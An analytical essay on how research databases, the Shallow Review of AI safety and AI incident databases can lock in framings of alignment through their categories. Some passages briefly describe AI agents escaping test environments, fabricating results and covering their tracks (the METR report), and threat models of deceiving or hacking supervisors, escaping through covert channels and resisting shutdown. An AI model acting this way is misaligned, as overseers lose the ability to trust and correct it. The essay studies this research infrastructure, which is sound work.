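# How the categories of a research database can lock in a framing of AI alignment

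## How a database schema can fix a framing

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Its results are scattered across papers, forum posts and code repositories, and several people have begun to collect them in databases. Anyone who builds one must first choose a schema, which defines the record types, fields and values the database allows. A schema for alignment work might have one record type for papers and another for research agendas (lines of work grouped by shared aims, methods or people), with a field for the problem under study and a fixed list of problems to pick from.

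An ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of thing a database recognises and the relations between them. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) gives a much-cited definition of an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view of the world that someone wants to represent for some purpose. A taxonomy is a set of categories, often arranged as a tree, into which people or programs sort records. Gruber noted that people often equate ontologies with taxonomies, but an ontology can also contain rules that constrain what its terms mean.

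A framing is a view of what the problem is, and it determines what counts as progress, failure or evidence. One researcher may see alignment as removing bad behaviours from a model one at a time, while another may see it as a matter of how models, firms and users deal with each other. If a model lies less often on a benchmark, the first researcher will be sure that this is progress, but the second may not be. Framing lock-in occurs when an early framing keeps shaping later work because leaving it has become difficult or hard to imagine. A schema can plausibly cause lock-in because people choose it early, often for convenience, and everything added to the database afterwards has to fit it.

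### Why people want the records

In the 2023 Shallow Review, an index of active AI safety agendas, an author signing as Gavin complained that the field has no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why", or of which ideas have only been renamed. He had seen the active agendas change completely in five years. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* therefore also tracks unsuccessful work.

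A dead end, in this sense, is an approach recorded as tried and given up, for whatever reason. Papers leave most of them out. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a file format that programs can query, the Agent-Native Research Artifact. Each dead end has its own entry, with a structured description of how it failed and links to the claims it bears on. *XScientist* (2026), a protocol for long-running automated research, uses an artifact of the same name to keep bugs and discarded branches alongside successes. These records are useful because an AI agent that inherits only the final successful experiment cannot tell whether someone changed the metric midway or dropped a failed baseline without saying so.

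Software is becoming a main reader of such records. Anthropic has already assigned ten well-characterised failures to automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments with little human direction. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that condenses each paper enough for an AI working on a specific problem to scan all the entries and choose which papers to read closely. Such an AI may see only the condensed entry for most papers.

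Aaron Scher, in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, concluded that a registry probably wouldn't be worth building, and suggested cheaper measures such as small grants for writing up negative results. Where an archive of failures does exist, its submission form can affect how those failures are described. The Failure Archive, a public website for failed projects and ideas, requires each submission to state a hypothesis, a method, a failure point and a "key misunderstanding". Anyone submitting an agenda that ended only because the money ran out will have to name a misunderstanding even though there was none.

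### Categories as commitments

Computer scientists studied this problem decades before anyone catalogued alignment research. In *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) observed that a program reasons about a stand-in for the world, and that any stand-in omits something. Choosing a representation therefore means choosing "how and what to see in the world". They called these choices ontological commitments and compared them to strong glasses, which sharpen one part of the view and blur the rest.

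Davis and colleagues' main example is medical diagnosis. MYCIN, an early diagnostic program, used rules that linked symptoms to diseases. INTERNIST, another, held a set of typical diseases and matched each patient against them. Both programs addressed the same task, but they committed their users to different views of it. INTERNIST's commitments also came in layers. Its designers first decided to think in prototypes, then made diseases the prototypes and arranged them by organ system, under headings such as "liver disease" and "kidney disease", and then decided which conditions counted as diseases. Davis and colleagues pointed out that this last layer was already openly disputed in medicine, with alcoholism and homosexuality among the contested cases.

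The layers matter for an alignment database because some are harder to object to than others. Users who think the list of failures is incomplete can ask for another value, but those who think failures are the wrong thing to sort by have to ask for a different database.

Gruber advised committing to as little as the shared purpose allows. In his example, a vocabulary for physical quantities, the first draft defined a quantity as a number in a particular computer format together with one of seven units, including the metre, the second and the kilogram. This definition was clear and consistent but needlessly restrictive, because what engineers mean by a quantity does not depend on any list of units. Gruber's second version let users add units of measure, and it deliberately left the definition of magnitude incomplete because he expected vectors and other kinds of magnitude to come later. His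 advice applies only partly to alignment. Engineers who exchange equations agree on what the exchange is for, but alignment researchers disagree about the purpose itself, so any judgement about which commitments are essential depends on someone's framing.

The other main source is a sociological study, Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which examines classifications at work in medicine, nursing and the racial bureaucracy of apartheid South Africa. It describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some work done. Ideally the boxes follow one consistent principle, never overlap and cover everything. Bowker and Star found no working system that met these conditions, and doubted that one could. "Each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another", they wrote, adding that this is inescapable and not in itself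 bad.

Items that fit none of a schema's named categories go into a residual category, such as "other", and its position affects how useful it is. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which health authorities use to code illness and causes of death, places "not elsewhere classified" throughout its lower branches and never uses it as a top-level heading. An uncertain cause of death is therefore recorded near the diseases it relates to. A schema with a single "other" at the top groups unlike items together, and people can learn little from the group.

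Bowker and Star's second observation is that people stop noticing classifications as they use them. They forget that anyone chose the categories, or why, and come to treat them as part of the subject matter. By then the system is also hard to change, because other systems depend on it. Lock-in, as defined above, consists of these two difficulties, thinking of leaving a system and actually leaving it.

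### Four routes

A schema can affect later research at four points. The first is entry, where it limits what anyone can record. Bowker and Star report that the original ICD had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets of the time. In an online discussion, *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions*, one commenter suggested a list of questions that every new alignment approach would have to answer before anyone took it seriously. Such a list would save time, but it would also exclude any approach that rejects the questions.

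Retrieval concerns what a query finds. If a library book is on the wrong shelf, a reader who trusts the catalogue will not find it, even though it is still in the building.

What a database counts determines what looks like a gap or like diversity. Hospitals used to have no codes for most of what nurses do, and one nurse told Bowker and Star that "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room". A group at the University of Iowa responded by classifying 336 nursing interventions, partly so that hospitals could cost and compare the work.

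Feedback occurs when people shape new work to fit the form. For example, American psychoanalysts learned to describe their patients in the biomedical terms of psychiatry's diagnostic manual because insurers would not pay otherwise, though many analysts rejected the manual in theory. They then began to use the terms among themselves. Bowker and Star used the term "convergence" for the end point of this process, when the world has changed to match the classification.

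### One record, followed through

Suppose a registry of alignment results has a form with three required fields: a target failure, a method and a metric. The first two are lists that end in "other", and the third takes a benchmark score. A researcher wants to submit an argument that alignment is not a property of a single model. In her example, two rival shops each let an AI agent set prices. Each agent follows its owner's instructions and passes every test when tested alone, but together they settle on a high price that neither owner asked for. She concludes that no test of one agent could have shown that the arrangement was safe.

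The record is invented, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made a similar argument about safety and misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that a model nobody can misuse is as unlikely as a computer nobody can use for bad ends. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. Which unit to assess is therefore still disputed, but the registry's form fixes the answer before anyone fills it in.

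When filling in the form, the researcher can recast her argument to fit it. The target failure becomes "collusion", the method becomes "multi-agent test", and the metric becomes the share of runs in which prices rose. This is a respectable experiment, but the entry only adds another failure to the list and omits her claim that the list uses the wrong unit of assessment. Alternatively, she can refuse to recast it, pick "other" twice, and persuade the maintainers to let her leave the score blank.

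A year later, an automated researcher queries the registry for every method that improved a benchmark score by at least 20%. The query doesn't return her record, because a blank field can't satisfy a numerical condition. A full-text search could still find it, and so could a language model that read every entry in full, but someone would have to think of running that search or pay for the model to read everything.

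Next the maintainers measure idea diversity, meaning how evenly ideas are spread across method families, which group ideas by technique. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i. If the registry holds 800 records, with 100 under each of eight methods (counting "other" as one), entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This is the highest value possible with eight categories, so the field looks as varied as it could be. But the same records can also be sorted by the unit they assess. If 799 concern a single model and only her record concerns several, entropy is about 0.01 bits out of a possible 1. The registry's charts can't show this because the schema has no field for the unit. A grid of failures against methods will show that nobody has tried the fifth method on the third failure, and a funder or an AI agent looking for neglected work will work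 on that gap.

A database's schema shapes the research that the database later records. Newcomers read the entry form and plan projects that fit its fields. Automated researchers learn what a result looks like from the records they can retrieve, then produce similar results, which become new records. If someone later proposes a field for the unit of assessment, the maintainers would have to recode the whole registry to accommodate one unusual entry under "other".

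### What the lock-in claim has to show

The maintainers can reasonably reply that they need some categories, since a record with no fields is only a document, and that every alternative schema would leave out something else. Davis and colleagues defended commitments on the same grounds, arguing that the world is too complex to reason about without guidance on what to ignore. Recording everything does not help either. A 1927 manual for coding simultaneous causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and Bowker and Star calculate that complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages. Doctors faced with too many choices fall back on favourite codes.

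An archive without categories would not be neutral either, because searches would favour whatever is most abundant, most cited or easiest to reach. Bowker and Star, drawing on Jo Freeman's essay "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", observed that people left to organise a digital library for themselves tend to settle for convenience. Several students told them that for a term paper they would take any five references they could get without walking across campus. In alignment research, the imbalance is large. The 2023 Shallow Review listed about 1,000 full-time workers on methods that adjust a model by training on its outputs, and four in a group that studied interactions between language models. The smaller line of work would be very hard to find in an unsorted archive. The review protected this minority view by giving it its own heading, with the same fields as the larger one.

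The lock-in claim can survive this objection, but it requires stronger evidence. Finding a one-sided schema followed by one-sided work is not enough, because the field may already have leaned that way and produced both. The evidence must show that the schema has an effect beyond that of the database's contents. In the cleanest test, an experimenter would arrange the same records under two schemas, give each version to comparable researchers, and compare what they find and propose. If the proposals do not differ, the contents shaped them rather than the schema. No one appears to have published such an experiment with automated alignment researchers, so the evidence has to come from similar cases, which isolate the schema's effect less well.

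Even a clear difference between the two groups would show only influence. Lock-in also requires the effect to last, and Bowker and Star themselves doubted that it is ever permanent, because a classification involves so many people and things that some will always resist it. Further evidence would come from how long the old categories survive after someone objects, how hard they are to replace, and whether people keep proposing the same kind of work after the form changes.

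## The Shallow Review: what counts as an agenda or an assumption

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is an annual survey of who is working on what in the field. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, is a project of Arb Research and covers work published between the end of November 2024 and the end of November 2025. The review has grown from about 200 links in the first edition, in 2023, to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because the authors looked harder. They publish it as a long forum post, a website, a spreadsheet and a code repository, so it can be used as both an article and a dataset.

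The data form a tree. A few broad headings, such as "Theory" or "Evals" (tests of what models can do or tend to do), branch into research agendas. The Shallow Review refers to about 70 agendas, and the published post has 74 entries at the tips of its branches. The entry for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, uses nearly every field in the schema. It starts with a short description and a "theory of change", which explains how the work would make AI safer. In this case, the theory is that if a model has learned something dangerous, such as virology or hacking, developers could erase it for much less than the cost of retraining. The entry then lists the general approach ("cognitive / engineering"), the target case ("pessimistic") and the alignment problems the agenda might help to solve. The rest gives names, funders, a critique, an estimate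 of 10 to 50 full-time staff, and links to 18 outputs.

### What makes something an agenda

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025) describes a research agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations. It gives three grounds for treating a body of work as one agenda: similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The tree has examples of each. Work on sparse coding shares a method, which is to break a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can interpret. The entries on corrigibility share an aim, which is AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. The Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a mathematical programme with about three full-time staff, is associated with Vanessa Kosoy.

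Each ground is sensible, but the choice between them determines which papers are grouped together. The entry for sparse coding lists 44 outputs, including papers on unlearning, hallucination and steering a model's behaviour. If the Shallow Review had sorted by aim, those papers would be in different parts of the tree, and sparse coding would no longer look like one of the largest agendas in the field. A newcomer who reads the tree will learn that one can work on sparse coding, but will find no entry for reducing hallucination, although several of the listed papers are about it.

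Agendas also vary greatly in size. The Shallow Review contrasts Anthropic's tightly organised work on neural circuits with "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model until its outputs improve. It calls iterative alignment enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious, and estimates that more than 500 people work on it. In the 2023 edition, Gavin wrote that this kind of work was "not really an agenda, but part of agendas", and that he had not seen any of the companies involved state the theory of change he attributed to them. By 2025 it filled six entries. Counting agendas to find out where the effort goes therefore gives a three-person programme the same weight as a branch of an industry.

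AE Studio's entry fits the unit worst. The company has about 15 people looking for good alignment ideas that others have overlooked. The Shallow Review describes this as "agenda-agnostic" but lists it in the tree as an agenda, under "Goal robustness". After publication, a commenter listed AE Studio's real outputs and reported that the three titles in the entry were made up, although their links worked. The one critique was also made up, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. The commenter suspected a language model. The authors had used language models for narrow tasks such as extracting metadata and formatting, and said that they watched the results closely. They have since corrected the titles and left the critique field empty. If a language model was responsible, the schema contributed to the error, because a field for critiques encourages whoever fills it in to find one.

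Before any sorting begins, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety excludes misuse, policy, strategy, resilience, AI rights, standards and legislation. The 2025 post also ignores most work on restraining AI capabilities. Its authors searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, took every paper by about 120 safety researchers, and went through the posts on two online forums. They included "steerability" because some academics use it as a competing term. They could easily miss a paper on the same subject that used other terms and was written by someone outside the 120.

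The Shallow Review admits to another bias, which matters more for a database meant to preserve neglected ideas. It tries to include work that is early and hard to make sense of, "but in general we fail and mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that one can already write a paper about. An idea that nobody has yet turned into a paper is unlikely to get an entry, and such ideas are also the most likely to be forgotten. The review warns that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance.

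### One agenda under two splits

In 2023 Gavin put most empirical work under two headings, "Understand existing models" and "Control the thing", which sorted it by purpose. In 2025 the Shallow Review replaced them with "black-box" and "white-box" safety, which sort work by the access it needs. A black-box method works with a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method examines or changes what happens inside the model.

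Activation engineering shows what difference this makes. It means changing a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it, for example to make its answers more honest. Gavin listed it twice. It appeared under "Understand", alongside efforts to map a model's circuits, as a way to test theories about how models work. It also appeared under "Control", as a "surgical model edit" that added another layer of defence on top of ordinary training. The 2025 edition lists it once, in the white-box half, and the entry's theory of change joins the two older texts with "Or".

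Activation engineering's closest neighbour is now "Monitoring concepts", an agenda for finding directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as deception, so that a monitor can raise an alarm. The pairing is useful because anyone who can find such a direction can also try to push the model along it. But a developer who wants a better-behaved model this year would compare activation engineering with further training, better prompts and filters on outputs, which are all now in the other half of the tree. In 2023, activation engineering shared a branch with most of its alternatives, under the heading of control.

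The new division between black-box and white-box work is also hard to apply consistently. "Inference-time: Steering" is listed as black-box, although its description begins with manipulating a model's internal representations. Unlearning is also listed as black-box, but the Shallow Review calls it a mixture and divides its outputs into "mostly black-box" and "mostly white-box". Of the 74 entries, 25 are listed as black-box, 14 as white-box, and 35 under other headings.

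Cross-references and repeated listings soften the effect. Many entries in the review have a "see also" line, and the one for steering leads to activation engineering. The same work can also appear in several places. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper on models that become broadly harmful after training on one narrow bad task, appears under OpenAI, character training, emergent misalignment and model diffing (the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model). A reader who starts in either half of the tree can find it. The arrangement still affects which work readers come across together, but they miss less than they would with a strict partition.

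*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) observed that a lot of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and concluded that either its taxonomy was wrong or trees were the wrong structure. The 2025 review kept a tree but dropped the large miscellaneous heading. The residual categories are now smaller and lower in the tree: "Other interpretability", "Other corrigibility" and "Other evals". Like the ICD's "not elsewhere classified", they keep an odd piece of interpretability research near the rest of the subject. Work that fits no branch is harder to place than before, which may be why AE Studio was filed under goal robustness.

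They also tried to have an AI revise the taxonomy from the bottom up to fit the papers, but the results "weren't very good". They do not explain how they judged this. An automatic taxonomy can be poor because it groups papers by superficial wording, but it can also seem poor to people who are used to different categories. The authors had drafted their own version from the previous year's list, their expertise and an early batch of papers before language models sorted most of the links into it. The old categories therefore had an advantage over any that the later papers might have suggested, although they then reclassified the papers by hand and split and merged many agendas.

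Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, made an earlier map of the field by collecting alignment writing and using an algorithm to group similar texts. They named the five resulting clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Neither of the Shallow Review's splits is among them, and AI governance, a whole cluster in 2022, is outside the Shallow Review's scope. The clusters also reflect human choices, since the researchers decided which texts to collect and what to call the groups. They predate most of the current work on large language models, so they are of little use for checking the 2025 tree.

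### Thirteen problems from one list

The problem field records which alignment problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded. The permitted answers come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, a 2023 post by David Dalrymple (davidad). Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) describes each item as "a core challenge or assumption in one particular view of the field", which it calls the orthodox view. Most of the items concern a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, whose goals may be wrong and whose supervisors may be unable to contain it. Three concern a "pivotal process", a course of action large enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

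| No. | Problem, in plain words | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human values are complex, and small errors in specifying them could be disastrous | 24 |
| 2 | An AI with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| 3 | A pivotal process may itself need dangerous AI capabilities | 1 |
| 4 | Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| 5 | AIs with very different goals will all tend to seek survival and resources | 8 |
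| 6 | A pivotal process may need plans too complex for people to check | 0 |
| 7 | A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| 8 | A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| 9 | People may be unable to strike a real bargain with a superintelligence | 3 |
| 10 | An AI with humanlike goals is not necessarily safe | 3 |
| 11 | Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
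| 12 | A confined AI might escape through covert channels | 8 |
| 13 | Any pivotal process should be fair to everyone | 4 |

An agenda can have several tags, and the counts add up to 128. Problems 1, 4 and 7 account for 79 of these, or 62%. This may be partly because researchers concentrate on these three problems and ignore the rest, but the figure also depends on how finely the list divides the subject. "Goals may not carry over to new situations" covers a huge range of research, whereas pivotal processes have three rows. If Dalrymple had written one row for pivotal processes and three for different failures of generalisation, the same research would look much more evenly spread.

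The Shallow Review tags its entry for unlearning with three problems from a fixed list: hacking the supervising software (8), humanlike minds that are not safe (10), and escape from confinement (12). None of these concerns a person who uses a model's knowledge of virology to do harm, though virology is the first example in the entry's theory of change. The list has no row for misuse, so whoever filled in the field could only choose the nearest problems or leave it blank. A reader who sees only the tags will get a wrong idea of what unlearning is for.

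Research on several AIs has the same difficulty. A paper on rival pricing agents, like those in the invented registry above, would have been hard to place under the 2023 headings but would fit well in "Multi-agent first", a new top-level branch in the 2025 tree. The theory of change for one agenda in that branch, "Theory for aligning multiple AIs", includes the objection that AI safety has traditionally concentrated on individual agents. The agenda has three tags: goals may not carry over, a superintelligence can fool its human supervisors, and a superintelligence can hack its software supervisors. None of these is about how AIs deal with one another. The Shallow Review changed its tree to make room for the objection but had no tag that could express it.

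The tags do not seem to favour one school, although Dalrymple wrote the list to explain his own plan. Guaranteed-Safe AI, the agenda closest to that plan, has five tags, and no entry has more. But three agendas in the multi-agent branch also have five, and two of them want to align AI with social practices or civic rules, which is a long way from formal proofs of safety. Agendas with broad ambitions get many tags because the authors guessed what each one would achieve if it succeeded, without asking how likely that was.

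### Which problem is most neglected?

Suppose a funder, or an automated researcher with a budget, uses the data to answer this question. The obvious query sorts the 13 problems by number of agendas. Problem 6 ranks lowest, with none, followed by problem 3, whose only agenda is Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for systems that model the world without acting in it. The funder might reasonably announce a programme on problem 6, which concerns plans too complex for people to check.

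Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists "0 agendas" for problem 6, but this count does not measure neglect. Its authors explained a year earlier that the problem was largely outside the review's scope, an explanation the review now omits. The count for problem 11, the fear that someone else will deploy an unsafe system first, has a similar defect. Competition between companies and between countries is largely a matter for policy, which the review deliberately excludes. The three agendas under problem 11 cover only the relevant technical work, and thousands of people could be working on the rest.

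Some large agendas don't enter the count. Fifteen of the 74 entries have no problem tag, including all six for iterative alignment, which more than 500 people work on. Control, which designs ways to get useful work from an AI that may be trying to sabotage it, has 22 outputs and no tag. A blank might mean that the authors considered the list and found nothing suitable, or that nobody filled in the field. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the problem listed for capability evals was "none; a barometer for risk". The 2025 entry has no problem field, so that informative answer is lost.

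Which problems look most neglected also depends on whether we count agendas or people. Problem 2, resistance to shutdown, has six agendas and problem 11 has three, so problem 11 looks twice as neglected by that count. The staffing estimates suggest the reverse, with between 30 and 135 people on problem 11 and between 13 and 45 on problem 2, though one of problem 2's agendas has no estimate. These estimates are rough, and they count people once for every problem their agenda addresses, but they are no worse a guide to effort than the number of agendas.

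Better data could correct all of these errors, but the query can only return problems that are on the list. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* links to work on several problems that are not on the list. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is about people slowly losing influence as AI takes over the functions of society, but its entry's tags are about specifying values and fair pivotal processes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, is in "Other evals", which has no problem tags. The list also has no row for collusion between AIs or for misuse. Both the list and the review's scope exclude the possibility that people might mistreat AI systems.

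The counts are still useful to someone who already holds the orthodox view. They show, for example, that few technical agendas address what would happen if people had to bargain with a superintelligence. But a user who has never heard of the orthodox view, or a program that has only the table, may treat "the least common problem in this field" as "the most neglected problem in AI safety". The data are enough to find the least common problem, but finding the most neglected one requires a judgement about which problems exist.

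### Approach and difficulty

The Shallow Review takes its other two classification fields from a scheme by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which it calls his "3x3". One field records an agenda's general approach and has four options, so the review's version of the grid is no longer three by three. The options are engineering (improving outputs by trial), behavioural (studying how outputs depend on inputs), cognitive (understanding the algorithms inside a model), and maths and philosophy (supplying concepts for the other three).

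The second field, the target case, records how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful to what it is doing, deception does not come easily to it, and dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. In the worst case, AIs commonly seek power, deceive people without practice, and hide messages in ordinary text. The pessimistic case is between these two.

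All of these assumptions are about what AI systems will be like. People can also be pessimistic because they expect companies to cut corners, or because they think a perfectly obedient AI would help a dictator, but the database field has no option for either view. "Aligning what?", an agenda that treats institutions, markets and cultures as things that might need aligning, is listed as "mixed".

In the published post, 34 of the 74 entries have a target case. Fourteen are "worst-case", ten are "pessimistic", six are "average" and four are "mixed" or "varies". These labels suggest that AI safety is mostly preparing for bad scenarios, but they leave out the largest bet on the optimistic scenario, iterative alignment, whose six entries have no target case. The Shallow Review's general theory of change for iterative alignment consists largely of assumptions: that deception is hard for a model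 that has not practised it, that no model develops an optimising process of its own, and that relevant capabilities are harder than alignment. These assumptions almost exactly match the review's definition of the optimistic case.

A smaller fault in the Shallow Review is that it uses different words for the same category. Its definitions use "optimistic" where the entries use "average", so an exact search for optimistic agendas finds nothing. Nine entries have "cognitive" in the approach field and another ten have "cognitivist", so a script that filters for "cognitive" would miss ten of the nineteen and give no sign that anything was wrong. A person, or a language model reading the entries in full, would see at once that the words mean the same thing.

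### The Graveyard

The review ends with three organisations that are active but published nothing that year, followed by a short list called the Graveyard, described as "known to be inactive". The 2025 list contains "Science of Evals" and half of FAIR, a research laboratory at Meta, including its work on a model design called JEPA. Neither item has a reason, a date or any of the fields that a live agenda gets. The authors checked with the people involved in most of the quiet agendas in case they had missed something.

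"Inactive" covers work that stopped for very different reasons. If a grant ran out, new funding could revive the work. If the person leading it took another job, it needs a successor more than it needs money. If someone proved that the idea cannot work, nobody should resume the work until they have found a flaw in the proof. An automated researcher will discard ideas that only lacked support if it treats every item in the Graveyard as refuted, and will repeat past failures if it treats them all as unfinished.

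The most informative dead end in the 2025 edition concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the main tool of sparse coding. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, published in 2025 by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reported that the tool had disappointed and that the team would put less effort into it. The review links to this twice, once among Google DeepMind's outputs and once among the critiques of sparse coding. But sparse coding is thriving, with an estimated 50 to 100 staff, so it cannot go in the Graveyard, and the schema has no other place to record that one team tried something, got disappointing results and moved on. People usually give up on an approach one team and one application at a time, but a database whose smallest unit is the agenda can record that an approach was abandoned only when everyone has stopped working on it.

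Other agendas have disappeared from the review without being moved to the Graveyard. In 2023 Gavin listed a plan to have an AI work out its own objective from a fully mathematical definition, with about three people and more than $438,000, and a one-person project to stop AI forecasters from manipulating the events they predict. Neither has an entry under its old name in 2025, and neither is in the Graveyard. He also listed "Social-instinct AGI", Steve Byrnes's research on the brain circuits behind human social instincts. The 2025 edition lists it as "Brainlike-AGI Safety", with much of the same wording and no mention of its former name. Readers can work this out by comparing the two editions, but the review's structure gives them little help, even though Gavin started it partly because nobody knew which ideas had been abandoned or renamed.

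### Where the warnings are

The Shallow Review openly acknowledges these weaknesses. It calls its problem list "noncanonical" and its taxonomy "specific to this year". It describes one branch as "things people happen to be doing, rather than a normative taxonomy" and another as not very clean conceptually. Its authors are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. Ten friends in AI safety read the draft, and the authors then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review. They also correct mistakes that people report in the comments.

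Most of these warnings are in prose, away from the data they qualify. "Noncanonical" is at the top of the website's page on the 13 problems, but the admission about legible work is on the methodology page, and neither page explains the zero beside problem 6. A person who reads the whole review will see most of the warnings, but someone who filters the spreadsheet, or an AI agent that looks up a count, doesn't need to open either page. They would be much more likely to see a warning stored as a value in the record. For problem 6, the website could simply show "out of scope" instead of a zero.

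Over three editions, the Shallow Review has replaced its main split, broken up the miscellaneous heading, added a branch for multi-agent work and dropped a field. In 2023 nearly every entry had a line for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, covering matters such as secrecy and commitment to the common good. Gavin declined to score anyone, and the line contained only a question mark. By 2025 it was gone.

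The problem list will be harder to remove. The Shallow Review used it in 2024 and 2025, and 59 entries now have tags that depend on it. Replacing it would mean judging all 74 agendas again and giving up any comparison with earlier years, so even people who doubt the list have a good reason to keep it. Two editions are too few to call this lock-in, and nobody has measured whether a researcher or funder ever chose a project because of the counts.

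## AI incident databases: what counts as a failure

The Shallow Review sorts research, including abandoned work in its Graveyard. Incident databases sort events in which an AI system did damage, so their editors have to decide what counts as damage and where one event ends and the next begins. Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) hoping it would do for AI what accident reports did for aviation. Its main intended users, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), are product managers, risk officers and engineers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which language models update daily from news reports. Neither database is mainly for alignment researchers, but an automated researcher studying how AI systems fail in practice would probably start with them.

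### What gets in

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors check that a submission describes a specific event, that an identifiable AI system helped to cause it, that there was harm or a credible near miss, and that at least one source supports the main facts. To assess causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not rule on whether the allegations are true. A warning about something that has not happened yet, such as a paper on a weakness in a class of models, becomes an "issue" instead.

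The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a stricter rule, under which an incident must lead to one of four kinds of actual harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is a "hazard". A near miss therefore counts as an incident in the AIID, but at most as a hazard in the OECD monitor.

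The two also build their records differently. An AIID editor attaches every report about the same event to one incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the editor adds the regulator's notice to the original record. The OECD monitor starts from clusters of news articles about the same event, and its software checks about 1,000 AI-related clusters a day. A small language model filters out those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies each of the rest as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model then writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. The software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to become a separate event.

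### Failures without victims

If a language model invents a legal citation and a lawyer files it with a court, Atherton and McGregor treat it as an incident, but if a colleague catches the same mistake in the draft, it is normally a product error or an issue. Their rule for near misses is similar. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near miss, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked.

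These rules suit a record of harm, but they exclude much of what alignment researchers need. Errors that stay inside a test are presumed to be out of scope. An agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails would probably be excluded too, since the environment's controls stopped it. The AIID will therefore mostly contain misbehaviour that got past the safeguards, so researchers cannot use it to work out how often safeguards succeed.

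METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted incidents by whether an agent deliberately acted against its users' intentions, so a case could qualify even if it harmed nobody. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 such cases, including escapes from test environments, made-up results and attempts by agents to cover their tracks.

Both databases have difficulty recording slow harms. AIID editors file a study of an overall pattern as an issue unless someone can trace the events behind it. The loss of human influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* may never have a date or a first victim. The OECD's definition is wider, since it includes a "circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm indirectly. But the monitor's software looks only at clusters of news articles, so a change that never makes the news on any particular day is never checked against that definition. News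 coverage is also biased. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AIID, noted that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational.

The AIID would handle the case of the two pricing agents better than the invented registry does. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include the people, tools and workflows around a model, so editors could record the failure without blaming either agent alone. The episode could qualify as an incident if someone could trace the sales at the inflated price, because the AIID requires that someone was harmed.

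### Labels for the same incidents

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), an account of the editors' own practice, argues that the metadata in a collection of incidents limits how useful it can be for preventing repeats. The database therefore lets different groups apply their own taxonomies to the same incidents. One taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, focuses on what kind of harm occurred and who suffered it.

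Another taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures, is about causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, first record the system's purpose, which is nearly always known, then its technology, which outsiders can often find out, and finally the technical cause of the failure. Outsiders seldom know the cause, so experts infer which causes are possible or likely. Someone who wants to prevent a repeat will care most about the cause, and this is also where the expert's own view of how AI fails has the most influence.

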